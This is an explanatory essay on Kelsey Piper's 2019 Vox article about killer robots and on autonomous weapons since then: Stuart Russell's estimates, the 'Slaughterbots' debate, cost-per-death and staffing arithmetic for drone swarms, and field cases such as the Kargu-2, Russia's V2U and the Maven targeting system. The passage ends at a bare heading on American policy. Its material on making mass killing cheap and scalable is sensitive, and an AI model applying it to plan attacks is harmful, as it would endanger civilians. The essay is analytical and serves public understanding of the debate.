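# Kelsey Piper's "Death by algorithm" (Vox, 2019) and autonomous weapons since then

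## What did the article say, and what was it based on?

"Death by algorithm: the age of killer robots is closer than you think" is an article by the American journalist Kelsey Piper about weapons that choose and kill people without a human decision. Vox, a US news site, published it on 21 June 2019 in Future Perfect, a section that covers current issues from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Piper had written for the section since 2018, often about risks of global catastrophe. The article described these weapons as a near-future development. In November 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz) cited a swarm of ten drones that had killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier.

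### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapons system, and newspapers call it a killer robot. An ordinary military drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot on the ground flies it over a video link, picks the target and launches the missile.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Piper quoted, had explained the difference three years before. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) asked readers to imagine an armed drone with its pilot replaced by something like a chess program and the vision software of a self-driving car. He returned to chess in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. The people who write a chess program do not choose its moves. They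 press "start", and within a few turns the program is in positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, whether an autonomous weapon strikes depends on what its camera picks up after launch, which is information that the person who launched it did not have.

Specialists describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, gave the Patriot anti-missile system as an example. The Patriot picks a target by rules that people wrote, then waits for someone to press a button. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, can work this way, firing unless the operator hits an abort button. A landmine has no human in the loop or on it, because nobody approves the explosion or can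 stop it.

Sources differ on which weapons count as autonomous. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) lists the Phalanx among weapons with no human in the loop, because a person may be allowed to intervene but cannot keep up with the machine. Russell leaves missile defences out of the debate because they target missiles, not people. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Russell said that British ministers set a far more demanding standard for what counts as an "autonomous weapon" than other countries did, because Russell could find no other way to understand their promise never to build one. A drone that uses facial recognition to hunt a person and strikes without anyone's approval is an autonomous weapon under all of these definitions except possibly the British one.

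### The scenario and the two experts

That drone is the weapon in Piper's scenario. Futurism's *Experts*, a short news item about the article, described drones upgraded with facial recognition so that they attack only the targets they identify. Someone takes an existing type of drone, adds facial recognition software, specifies whom it should look for and releases it. The drone searches, finds a match and attacks.

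In the drone scenario, a person still decides who is on the list. The Conversation's article distinguishes a "policy loop", in which someone sets the rules for whom to attack, from a "firing loop", in which someone applies those rules to a particular target. People in this scenario remain in the policy loop but not in the firing loop. The machine has no aims of its own and does not rebel, which is one reason the Terminator films are a poor guide to it.

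Futurism also raised a concern about accuracy, since facial recognition often misidentifies people. By contrast, Russell argued in the 2022 essay that the campaigners' early focus on accidental targeting was a strategic mistake, because it drew attention away from what the weapons could do when they worked.

Futurism quoted two of Piper's sources. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, said the real concern is "simpler technologies that are much nearer" and already at the prototype stage, rather than the distant science fiction people imagine when they hear "killer robots". Russell said autonomous weapons are technically easier than self-driving cars because a weapon can fail far more often and still be useful. He added that people in related fields thought they could build "a very effective weapon in less than two years".

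Walsh had made the same point elsewhere, with less precise dates. Intagliata, in *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, quoted Walsh as saying that the simpler technologies were "at best a few years away". Walsh's own essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, gives a figure of less than a decade, while the two-year claim was Russell's.

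Both men were campaigning for a ban. The NZ Herald reported that Walsh had joined forces with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which brings together scientists and human rights advocates. He had also helped to organise a 2015 open letter against the weapons, which Russell had helped to launch. Russell had also argued for a ban at the United Nations. Both signed a 2018 pledge to take no part in developing such weapons, according to *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies.

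Readers of the article should know this, because a campaigner for a ban has a reason to stress how close the weapons are. But that motive is a weaker reason for suspicion than it seems. By Russell's account, a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners was telling people that the weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, and so was Human Rights Watch, which had recruited him to the cause in 2013. The short estimate came from roboticists. Some of the people who gave long estimates had their own motives. In 2016 the British defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told AI researchers that fully autonomous systems were unlikely for many years, while explaining why it was too soon to ban them.

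### What Russell's two years measured

The estimate was at least four years old when Vox printed it. In 2015 Russell had to tell diplomats how soon autonomous weapons would be feasible. They were meeting in Geneva, where members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) discuss such weapons. According to the 2022 essay, his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

In January 2016, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Russell described a much larger version of the weapon, a swarm of tens of millions of armed six-rotor drones sent to kill, for example, all the men of a certain age in a city. The Conversation reported that he estimated it would take 18 to 24 months to develop with funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Sir Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called the vision "extreme".

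Russell gave the most careful version in a December 2017 interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder, 2017). Russell thought that a capable team could, in a few months, build a single quadcopter that could fly into a building, find a particular person by face and hand over a rose "or something like that". Russell guessed that it would take less than two years, with a wartime crash programme, to produce miniaturised, mass-produced weapons that could dodge and could attack one person several at a time.

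In the sentence that Futurism quoted from Vox, "a very effective weapon" could mean a handful of converted quadcopters or the output of a factory, and the condition of a crash programme is missing. The Bulletin interview is a better guide to what Russell meant by two years, but it still leaves unclear how long an ordinary arms company would need on an ordinary budget.

The estimate also hardly changed. It was 18 months in 2015, 18 to 24 months in 2016, and under two years in both 2017 and 2019. If these had been forecasts of when the weapons would appear, the first deadline would have passed by the middle of 2017. They make sense as estimates of how long the work would take once somebody with money decided to start it. Such estimates are hard to disprove, because if no government runs the crash programme, nobody finds out how long it would have taken.

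In the 2022 essay, Russell listed four things that an autonomous weapon needs and argued that all of them existed by 2015. The first is a vehicle, and quadcopters were on sale in sizes from three centimetres to a metre. The second is the ability to perceive its surroundings, and the software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles in video. The third is the ability to make tactical decisions, which was within reach of programs that played multiplayer video games. The fourth is a way to kill, and remotely piloted drones already carried guns and guided missiles. This list is decent evidence for Russell's claim to Crowder that the weapon needed "a good engineering effort" and no research breakthrough. It is weaker evidence for any particular number of months, because engineering schedules usually slip at the stage of joining working parts into a reliable product.

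The inventory also isn't evidence of when anyone would field the weapon. Before deploying a working weapon, a government must choose to buy it, run trials, and complete the legal review that international law requires of new weapons. Futurism's headline skipped these steps, saying that experts thought it would be "relatively easy" to deploy killer robots by 2021. Russell had used "relatively easy" to describe putting a weapon together. The headline writer added two years to 2019, replaced building with deploying, and attributed one expert's view to several.

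Futurism's conflation of the two ideas was partly excusable, because the campaign had already conflated them. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* quoted the 2015 open letter that Russell and Walsh promoted, which described deployment as feasible, practically if not legally, "within years, not decades".

### "Slaughterbots"

The best-known earlier depiction of the face-recognising drone is the film "Slaughterbots", which runs for just under eight minutes and premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. Russell started the project, the Future of Life Institute paid for it, and the effects company Space Digital helped make the film.

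The film has two storylines. In the first, the chief executive of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, presents a tiny drone on stage in the style of a phone launch. The drone has face recognition, evasive flight and an explosive charge. It does some tricks and then blows open a mannequin's head. In the second, unknown attackers get hold of the drones. Swarms kill members of the US Congress, all from one party according to Breaking Defense's summary, and then university students in several countries. At the end, Russell speaks to the camera and asks viewers to join the effort to stop such weapons.

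Russell told Crowder that the idea came from a failure to communicate. A very senior Defense Department official had assured Russell, in all seriousness, that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer system in the Terminator films. Nobody in the campaign had been worried about that. Russell wrote a one-page treatment, but little of it survived. The production company invented the sales presentation, and the drone on stage is entirely computer-generated.

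Many of Russell's colleagues in AI nevertheless took the presentation for a real product launch. The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Paul Scharre, who had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, accepted the technology but disputed the film's other assumptions. That exchange continued in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). The film soon had millions of views, and Russell noticed with some pleasure that news outlets began to illustrate the subject with stills from it instead of pictures of Terminators. Many of Piper's readers could therefore have already known the scenario by June 2019.

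### Who took the article up

Much of the response to the article that can be traced came from people already inclined to agree with it. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists it in the bibliography of its page on autonomous weapons. One editor of that page had doubts about a different link, to a campaign website, and suspected that material such as "Slaughterbots" was too alarmist. The Future of Life Institute included the article in the news feed of its own campaign site, in an entry dated the day the article came out.

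One critical reader was Robert Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University. *The Case for Killer Robots* (Marks, 2020), published the following January, argues that the United States must keep developing lethal AI because its adversaries will. The introduction begins with a series of "doomsday headlines", and the first, credited only to "one article", matches the second half of Piper's title word for word. A page later, Marks concedes that the drones in "Slaughterbots" are "within our grasp". He thus accepts Russell's technical point but concludes that the United States should build such weapons first.

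Piper later left Vox and is now a staff writer at the magazine The Argument. Piper came closest to returning to the subject in 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, including in autonomous weapons. The government declared the company a "supply chain risk". jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* cites Piper's view that not a single constituency should endorse that step. That is a judgement on how the government treated a supplier, and it doesn't show what Piper now thinks about drones that pick their own targets.

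## Could cheap drones that choose their own targets make mass killing easier?

A drone that finds one person by recognizing their face is suited to assassination. To kill large numbers of people with such drones, an attacker would have to acquire thousands and launch them close together, without a pilot for each one. Campaigners for a ban think the technology is heading in that direction. Their critics mostly accept that this is technically feasible, but doubt that the wrong people could get so many drones or that so many would reach their targets.

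### Why an army would remove the pilot

Toby Walsh, in the essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, called the radio link the weakest part of a remotely piloted drone. An enemy can jam the link and cut off the pilot, but a drone that finds and strikes its target by itself has no link to jam. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, describes jamming as the most important anti-drone tool of the war in Ukraine, which supports Walsh's point. But Choussat also describes drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The cable keeps a person in control and can't be jammed, so jamming is only sometimes a reason to remove the pilot.

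Autonomous weapons can also react faster than people. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* quotes a US Army acquisitions officer, Bruce Jette, on a targeting system for tanks: "It's a lot faster than me." Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who disputed "Slaughterbots", told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that warships have had automatic missile defences since the 1980s because people react too slowly. He expects the practice to spread, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to a rival that doesn't. This argument applies when machines fight machines. It is a weak reason to automate a drone that hunts individuals, because a human pilot can react fast enough to follow a person on foot.

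Autonomy makes a much bigger difference to staffing. Flying 10,000 remotely piloted drones at once takes about 10,000 pilots. If the drones find their own targets, they need only a crew to prepare and release them. Walsh wrote that one programmer could command thousands.

The war in Ukraine shows roughly how many people piloted drones require. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, estimated in Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026) that Russia's drone force grew from 86,000 people at the start of the year to 114,000 by 1 May. According to NV's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews*, the average Ukrainian strike crew makes about three confirmed hits a month. At that rate, 10,000 hits in a month would require more than 3,300 crews. If each crew made ten hits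 a month, the standard Brovdi wants, it would still require 1,000 crews.

However, an attacker needs one pilot per drone only when the drones fly at the same time. A pilot who loses one drone can fly another. Brovdi's branch reported 1.7 million sorties in twelve months, or about 4,700 a day, with a small fraction of Ukraine's military personnel. Piloted drones can therefore kill a great many people over a year. Autonomy would let an attacker kill that many at once, before anyone could respond. Scharre adds that 10,000 drones each looking for a target are very different from 10,000 working together. Without coordination, several may chase the same person while others find nobody. Autonomous drones also still need people to build, store and transport them. Even so, the staffing argument is the best-supported part of the case, because it depends more on arithmetic than on forecasts.

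### How often a weapon may fail

In the 2022 essay, Russell added a number to his comparison between weapons and self-driving cars, writing that a weapon that works 80% of the time is "perfectly adequate" by military standards and that anyone who needs better odds can send three. If each has an 80% chance and they fail independently, at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because bad weather or a shared software fault could stop all three.

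Russell set a lower standard in a February 2023 interview with Zeta Alpha, an AI company, saying that 50 or 60% reliability is "pretty good" for a weapon. He pointed out that soldiers in the Second World War fired more than a thousand bullets for every casualty, whereas a self-driving car has to be 99.999999% reliable. That last figure isn't a measurement, but cars do need to be much more reliable than weapons. An army would buy a missile that missed one time in three, but no regulator would accept a car that hit a pedestrian on one trip in a hundred.

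Armies have since accepted far worse odds than Russell's. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that less than 10% of Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design, hit their targets. Each costs an estimated $35,000, and CSIS still ranks the Shahed as the most cost-effective munition Russia uses for long-range strikes.

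All of these numbers measure how useful a weapon is to the attacker, not whether it can tell civilians from soldiers, which the laws of war require under the principle of distinction. Suppose an army launches 10,000 drones and half of them strike their intended targets. The success rate is 50% whether the other 5,000 all crash in empty fields or 500 of them each kill a bystander.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued more generally in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020) that the gap between what is effective and what is lawful may be wider for weapons than for any other use of AI.

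An army doesn't want its drones to kill its own soldiers. According to Choussat, people still fly the drones in Ukraine largely because software cannot yet reliably tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. Someone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately doesn't face that problem, so Choussat concludes that mass terror needs less autonomy than combat does.

### What a death costs

In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* (2015), Russell guessed that an arms race could eventually bring the price down to $10 a drone. In the Zeta Alpha interview, he compared the weapons with landmines, which sell for about $6. Both numbers are about what drones might eventually cost if they were mass-produced. The landmine price is a poor guide to that cost because landmines don't have to fly or see.

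Aguirre assumed that small armed drones could be mass-produced for $100 each and that half would succeed, which comes to $200 per death. He doubled this to $400 to cover delivery. At that price, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million, which Aguirre compared with the billions it costs to develop nuclear weapons. If only 10% of the drones succeeded, which is the Shahed's hit rate, the estimate would rise to $2,000 per death.

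Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, a 2026 review by an organisation that advises donors, cites Aguirre's estimate as "below $400" and adds that Ukraine's drones are "almost there", at around $1,000 per Russian soldier killed. The review gives no source for the $1,000, but Brovdi has given two similar figures. One was $878, from an interview with The Economist that Mazurenko reported in *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (2026). The other was about $918, from data he shared for Reuters' *Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia* (2026). Reuters could not verify the data.

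The $878 covers only equipment and supplies. It leaves out the pay and training of the people who fly the drones, an expense that autonomy would cut.

Some of the people in the count also probably survived. Reuters reported from Brovdi's data that drone forces killed more than 50,900 Russians in the first five months of 2026, or 337 a day. At that rate, deaths alone would reach 123,000 in a year. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone commander says his branch killed or wounded 102,000 Russians* (2026) gives his lower total for a whole year, which includes the wounded. The simplest explanation is that the five-month count includes wounded soldiers too, although the pace may have risen or the two counts may cover different units. If half of the people counted in the $918 figure survived, the cost per death doubles.

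Choussat's numbers support this. He mentions $500 drones and says that three quarters of some types never reach their targets. Together, these imply about $2,000 worth of drones for each one that arrives. Brovdi's average may be lower because of cheaper or reusable models, but it looks like the favourable end of the range.

The drones were also mostly not autonomous. In July 2026 Choussat wrote that people still pilot most small attack drones and hand over only the last leg of the flight to software, an arrangement known as terminal guidance. The $1,000 therefore covers equipment but not pilots' wages, and it comes from attacks on soldiers at a front, where the pilots had an army's support. It is good evidence that the hardware is cheap, but very weak evidence of what a death would cost without pilots, and even weaker evidence of what it would cost a group without an army's support.

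The price may keep falling. *Scaling to autonomous war drones*, a newsletter article, puts it at about $1,650 in 2024 and calculates that it would fall to $270 to $400 by 2030 if the trend continued. The article treats $500 to $900 as the more cautious forecast, because the other side will respond with nets, jamming and dispersed troops.

### Killing without many willing people

Cheap weapons matter more if they let a few people do what used to take thousands. Walsh wrote that anyone who wanted to do large-scale harm once had to raise an army, persuade it to follow orders, train it and feed it. Aguirre uses the same idea to define a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many others with little organisation in support. Guns and tanks don't meet the definition, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in proportion to the number of people using them. Aguirre also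 lists the restraints that usually stop one person from killing another, including the fear of capture and a moral aversion to killing, and argues that a programmable weapon weakens all of them.

Russell and Aguirre both add that the attacker can choose the victims. Russell wrote that a swarm could kill all the members of an ethnic or religious group in a city and leave the buildings intact. Aguirre thinks this makes such weapons more likely to be used than nuclear ones, because attackers who believe their victims deserve to die will have fewer qualms. Russell also warns that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without any single step as obvious and calamitous as a nuclear strike.

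Peter Lee, who studies politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, thought this was scaremongering. In a response to "Slaughterbots", he pointed out that killers in Rwanda murdered 850,000 people in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools, and that terrorists in Europe have used ordinary vehicles. He argued that selective drones would be "hugely costly" to develop for mass use, beyond the means of terrorists and most militaries. Lee is right that mass killing doesn't need advanced technology. But the Rwandan genocide needed a great many people willing to kill by hand, and Walsh and Aguirre fear that autonomous weapons would remove that requirement. Lee's claim about cost also looks less plausible now for armies, although Ukraine's drones are piloted and so don't show what selective ones would cost.

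Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, replying alongside Lee, expected guns to remain the main instruments of political violence for some time. He worried that targeting systems designed to reduce casualties could be used for a "selective cull" in a sectarian war. Selection is the harder task, however, because a camera cannot see someone's religion and guesses from appearance would produce many errors. Those errors might deter a government that fears for its reputation, but they would matter much less to a militia bent on ethnic killing.

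### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre wrote that the film "works great" as propaganda and "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of the film's assumptions: governments mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, they fail to keep the drones from terrorists, the terrorists are capable of large coordinated attacks, and there is no effective defence. Scharre called these assumptions "questionable, at best".

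Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark answered point by point in early 2018. In his reply for CNAS, Scharre noted that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how it will play out, for political and institutional reasons as much as engineering ones. This describes the dispute fairly, and improvements in drones alone cannot settle it.

Scharre wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the film's drones. Russell told Popular Science in 2015 that he expected countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons or clouds of counter-drones, but doubted they would work against millions of attackers. Evidence from Ukraine supports both views. Nets now cover miles of road there, and defenders stop most drones of some types. Yet by Choussat's account, drones still cause 80% of the casualties, even though the soldiers expect them. Choussat argues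 that nets and interceptors can protect particular places but would struggle to cover a whole city, and that somebody has to install them before an attack. It is therefore unclear how a city would fare, and the outcome would depend on how much its government spent on defences in advance.

Scharre thought that governments could keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but he also wrote that the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop". Russell partly agrees. He told Zeta Alpha that nothing would contain the software, and proposed that manufacturers check anyone who tries to buy quadcopters in very large numbers. Such checks would work only if bulk supply can be controlled, which is close to what Scharre said. Choussat is more pessimistic, because sanctions failed to keep ordinary components from Russia and a friendly state could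 arm a terrorist group.

Kyle Bogosian, who has defended autonomous weapons in debates among effective altruists, took the supply objection further in a comment on Aguirre's post. He argued that filling an order for hundreds of thousands of killing machines is a big industrial job, beyond any non-state actor (an armed group, criminal organisation or individual not acting for a government). He found it unrealistic that a military would build such drones and then lose them to terrorists. He also doubted that the attack would work, because cheap drones have a short range, the alarm would spread quickly, most people are indoors at any given time, and the batteries would soon run down. Choussat expects designers to ease the energy limit, but Bogosian's point about industrial scale is harder to answer without assuming a state sponsor.

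In the same 2018 reply for CNAS, Scharre mentioned that a non-state group had just launched thirteen homemade drones at a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted larger and more autonomous attacks, though not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". *Moving Targets* (2025), from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, calls small commercial drones in extremists' hands a rapidly growing threat. To launch thousands of drones rather than thirteen, a group would need a factory or a supplier.

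A government already has both, so the supply objection doesn't apply to states, and the main uncertainty is motive. Choussat thinks that most countries have little reason to build indiscriminate swarms, since armies want weapons that can discriminate, but that a weaker state might want them as a deterrent. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* sets much stricter conditions for a global catastrophe, including drones that cost less than $1 each and defences that lag behind. A massacre in a single city would not require drones that cheap or a worldwide failure of defences.

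## Which autonomous weapons have been used since 2019?

Militaries had weapons that picked their own targets long before Piper's article. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Many are defensive, like the Phalanx gun on warships. *Warfare* also cites Israel's Iron Dome, which detects incoming objects by radar and uses their speed and direction to decide whether to fire.

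Some attack weapons also worked without supervision. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead can fire a missile that flies some distance, switches on a sensor and destroys the radar it detects. Nobody checks at that point whether the radar is on a hospital roof. Israel's Harpy also hunts radars by itself. It is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it and destroys itself.

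Radars are easy for software to recognise. In a 2024 Scientific American article, *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?*, the security analyst Zak Kallenborn pointed out that a child walking down the street won't be carrying a radar. Kallenborn thought weapons that rely on a camera were "much, much more prone to error". Piper's scenario involved a cheap drone that used a camera to find people. The best-supported example of a similar weapon since 2019 is the V2U, a Russian drone, but the case that first drew wide attention came from Libya.

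### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey had supplied the government with the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition. The claim that this weapon hunted people comes from two paragraphs of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021).

The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and ...", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

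The word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary piloted drones carried out any particular attack. "Programmed to" describes what the software allowed, and an operator could still have chosen the targets by video. The passage also attributes no deaths to the Kargu-2. A press report from the time, collected by the AI Incident Database, noted that the panel did not say whether there were any casualties.

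The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media, so it is hard for outsiders to check. The account is decent evidence that Turkey delivered a weapon capable of attacking without an operator, but it doesn't establish that anyone used the weapon that way. Three years later, Scientific American still described the supposed deaths as "rumours". The panel also listed a Harpy among the arms that reached the Tripoli government's side.

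### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Most so-called AI drones in Ukraine are piloted drones with terminal guidance. Once the pilot picks a target, the software stores its image and follows it even if it moves, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone keeps flying toward the target. One Ukrainian system, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.

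CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, estimates that the software raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a unit can use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. Few drones had the software at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

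Adoption then sped up. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says large-scale use of AI guidance on short-range drones began in 2025. In 2026 it spread to larger fixed-wing drones, which began striking Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 AI systems in use and more than 200 companies making AI-enabled drones. The ministry wants every drone at the front to have AI software. These figures don't show how many drones have it now or how many can choose a target.

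The ministry states that a human operator makes the final decision on whom to attack. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (March 2026) likewise describes the AI as "still mainly human-in-the-loop". Official assurances about a sensitive subject deserve some caution, but one practical reason to believe this one is that the software still makes crude errors. CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* reports that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators double-check what it has locked onto.

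The 70–80% success rate measures how often a drone reaches a target that a person has already picked, so it doesn't confirm Russell's argument that 80% reliability is enough for a weapon. Ukrainian forces also expect the drone to land only within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The ministry says that one of its programs for finding targets detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in drone video, taking 2.2 seconds per item. That figure doesn't include false alarms, which matter most to any civilians nearby.

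Automation has gone further in drones that intercept other drones. In 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed in a combat trial, with 95% of the process from launch to destruction automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes the operator's remaining role as a single click. As with the Phalanx, misidentifying a target is less likely to kill a civilian than it would be with a drone that targets people.

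### Drones that pick their own targets

The word "autonomous" is used loosely, which makes it hard to tell how far either side has gone beyond terminal guidance. CSIS notes that Ukrainians often apply it to any unmanned vehicle. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines by remote control. Russell told Scientific American in April 2024 that it was "pretty well accepted" that Ukraine was already using fully autonomous weapons. CSIS, looking at roughly the same period, concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield.

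One possible exception is the swarm near Bakhmut that Castellanos-Jankiewicz cited, which reportedly killed two soldiers in 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises a New Scientist report, the quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones cut their communications link and searched for targets in what the developers called "Terminator mode". If this happened as described, the software chose the victims without anyone approving the strikes.

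The claim comes only from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He wants Ukraine to relax its rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. His claim is specific and plausible, and he is in a position to know, but independent confirmation would be difficult because a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that other developers also acknowledge having systems that can attack soldiers without human input, but this does not show that the systems have been used.

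The evidence about Russia's V2U drone is better because Ukraine has the wreckage. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run image recognition, but no communication equipment that would let an operator control the drones. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* quotes Ukraine's military intelligence service as saying the V2U can "autonomously search and select targets".

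A missing radio is strong evidence that nobody approved the final attack, but weaker evidence about how the drone chose its target, since a drone without a radio could also fly to a location programmed in advance. CSIS also relies on the drones' behaviour, including independent target selection and flight in coordinated groups. Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but the hardware and the observations support the same conclusion.

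Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in drone communications, said that a group of V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, and selected them as targets. The drones first formed a circle, using colours painted on their wings to recognise one another. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) suggests that either the software could not reliably tell civilian targets from military ones, or its makers had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers on both sides often use them. Both explanations assume that the drones chose the targets themselves. CSIS reports that Russia has kept developing and deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties.

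As in Piper's scenario, nobody approves the Russian drone's attack, but the drone looks for types of target rather than a named individual. Reports of a weapon that sounded closer to her scenario circulated in May 2026. Founders Pledge mentioned "early reports" of a Ukrainian drone that locks onto Russian soldiers' faces and then fires. Litnarovych, in *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces*, traces the claim to Dva Mayora, a pro-war Russian military channel on Telegram. The channel reported "signs of auto-guidance on facial contours" and on a heat signature loaded into the drone.

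Nobody has independently verified this. A Ukrainian channel that watched footage of the strike saw a drone with a directional charge fly up and fire from about ten metres. The Under Reported War (2026) reports that David Hambling, writing for Forbes, also thought a skilled pilot and a specialised warhead were the more likely explanation. Even if the Russian channel is right, guiding a drone towards the outline of a face only requires software that can distinguish a face from a helmet or a tree, whereas assassinating a particular person would require software that can identify whose face it is.

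### Software that proposes targets

The drone scenario leaves out targeting support systems, a kind of automation that Founders Pledge considers much more destructive than drone combat. These systems search through data and propose targets, and people then decide whether to strike. They are not autonomous weapons, because the software cannot start an attack, but they can still contribute to a great many deaths.

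Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case. Media reports in 2024 raised concerns that the Israeli military had used AI to build a database of tens of thousands of suspected militants. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, the military said it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives". Founders Pledge writes that AI let Israel identify and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. If the reports and that estimate are both right, people still approved the strikes but had far more proposals to judge.

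The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Horowitz describes it as a dashboard for senior commanders. It combines classified and public information about the enemy and can generate increasingly specific recommendations. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is one target every 86 seconds on average, although several teams can review targets at once.

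One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

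Horowitz worries more about dashboards like Maven than about drone swarms because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its reliability justifies. Armies can train soldiers to resist it, but the same training and procedures don't necessarily reach senior leaders. His worry is reasonable, and requiring a human in the loop doesn't remove it, because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen still counts as being in the loop.

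### American policy

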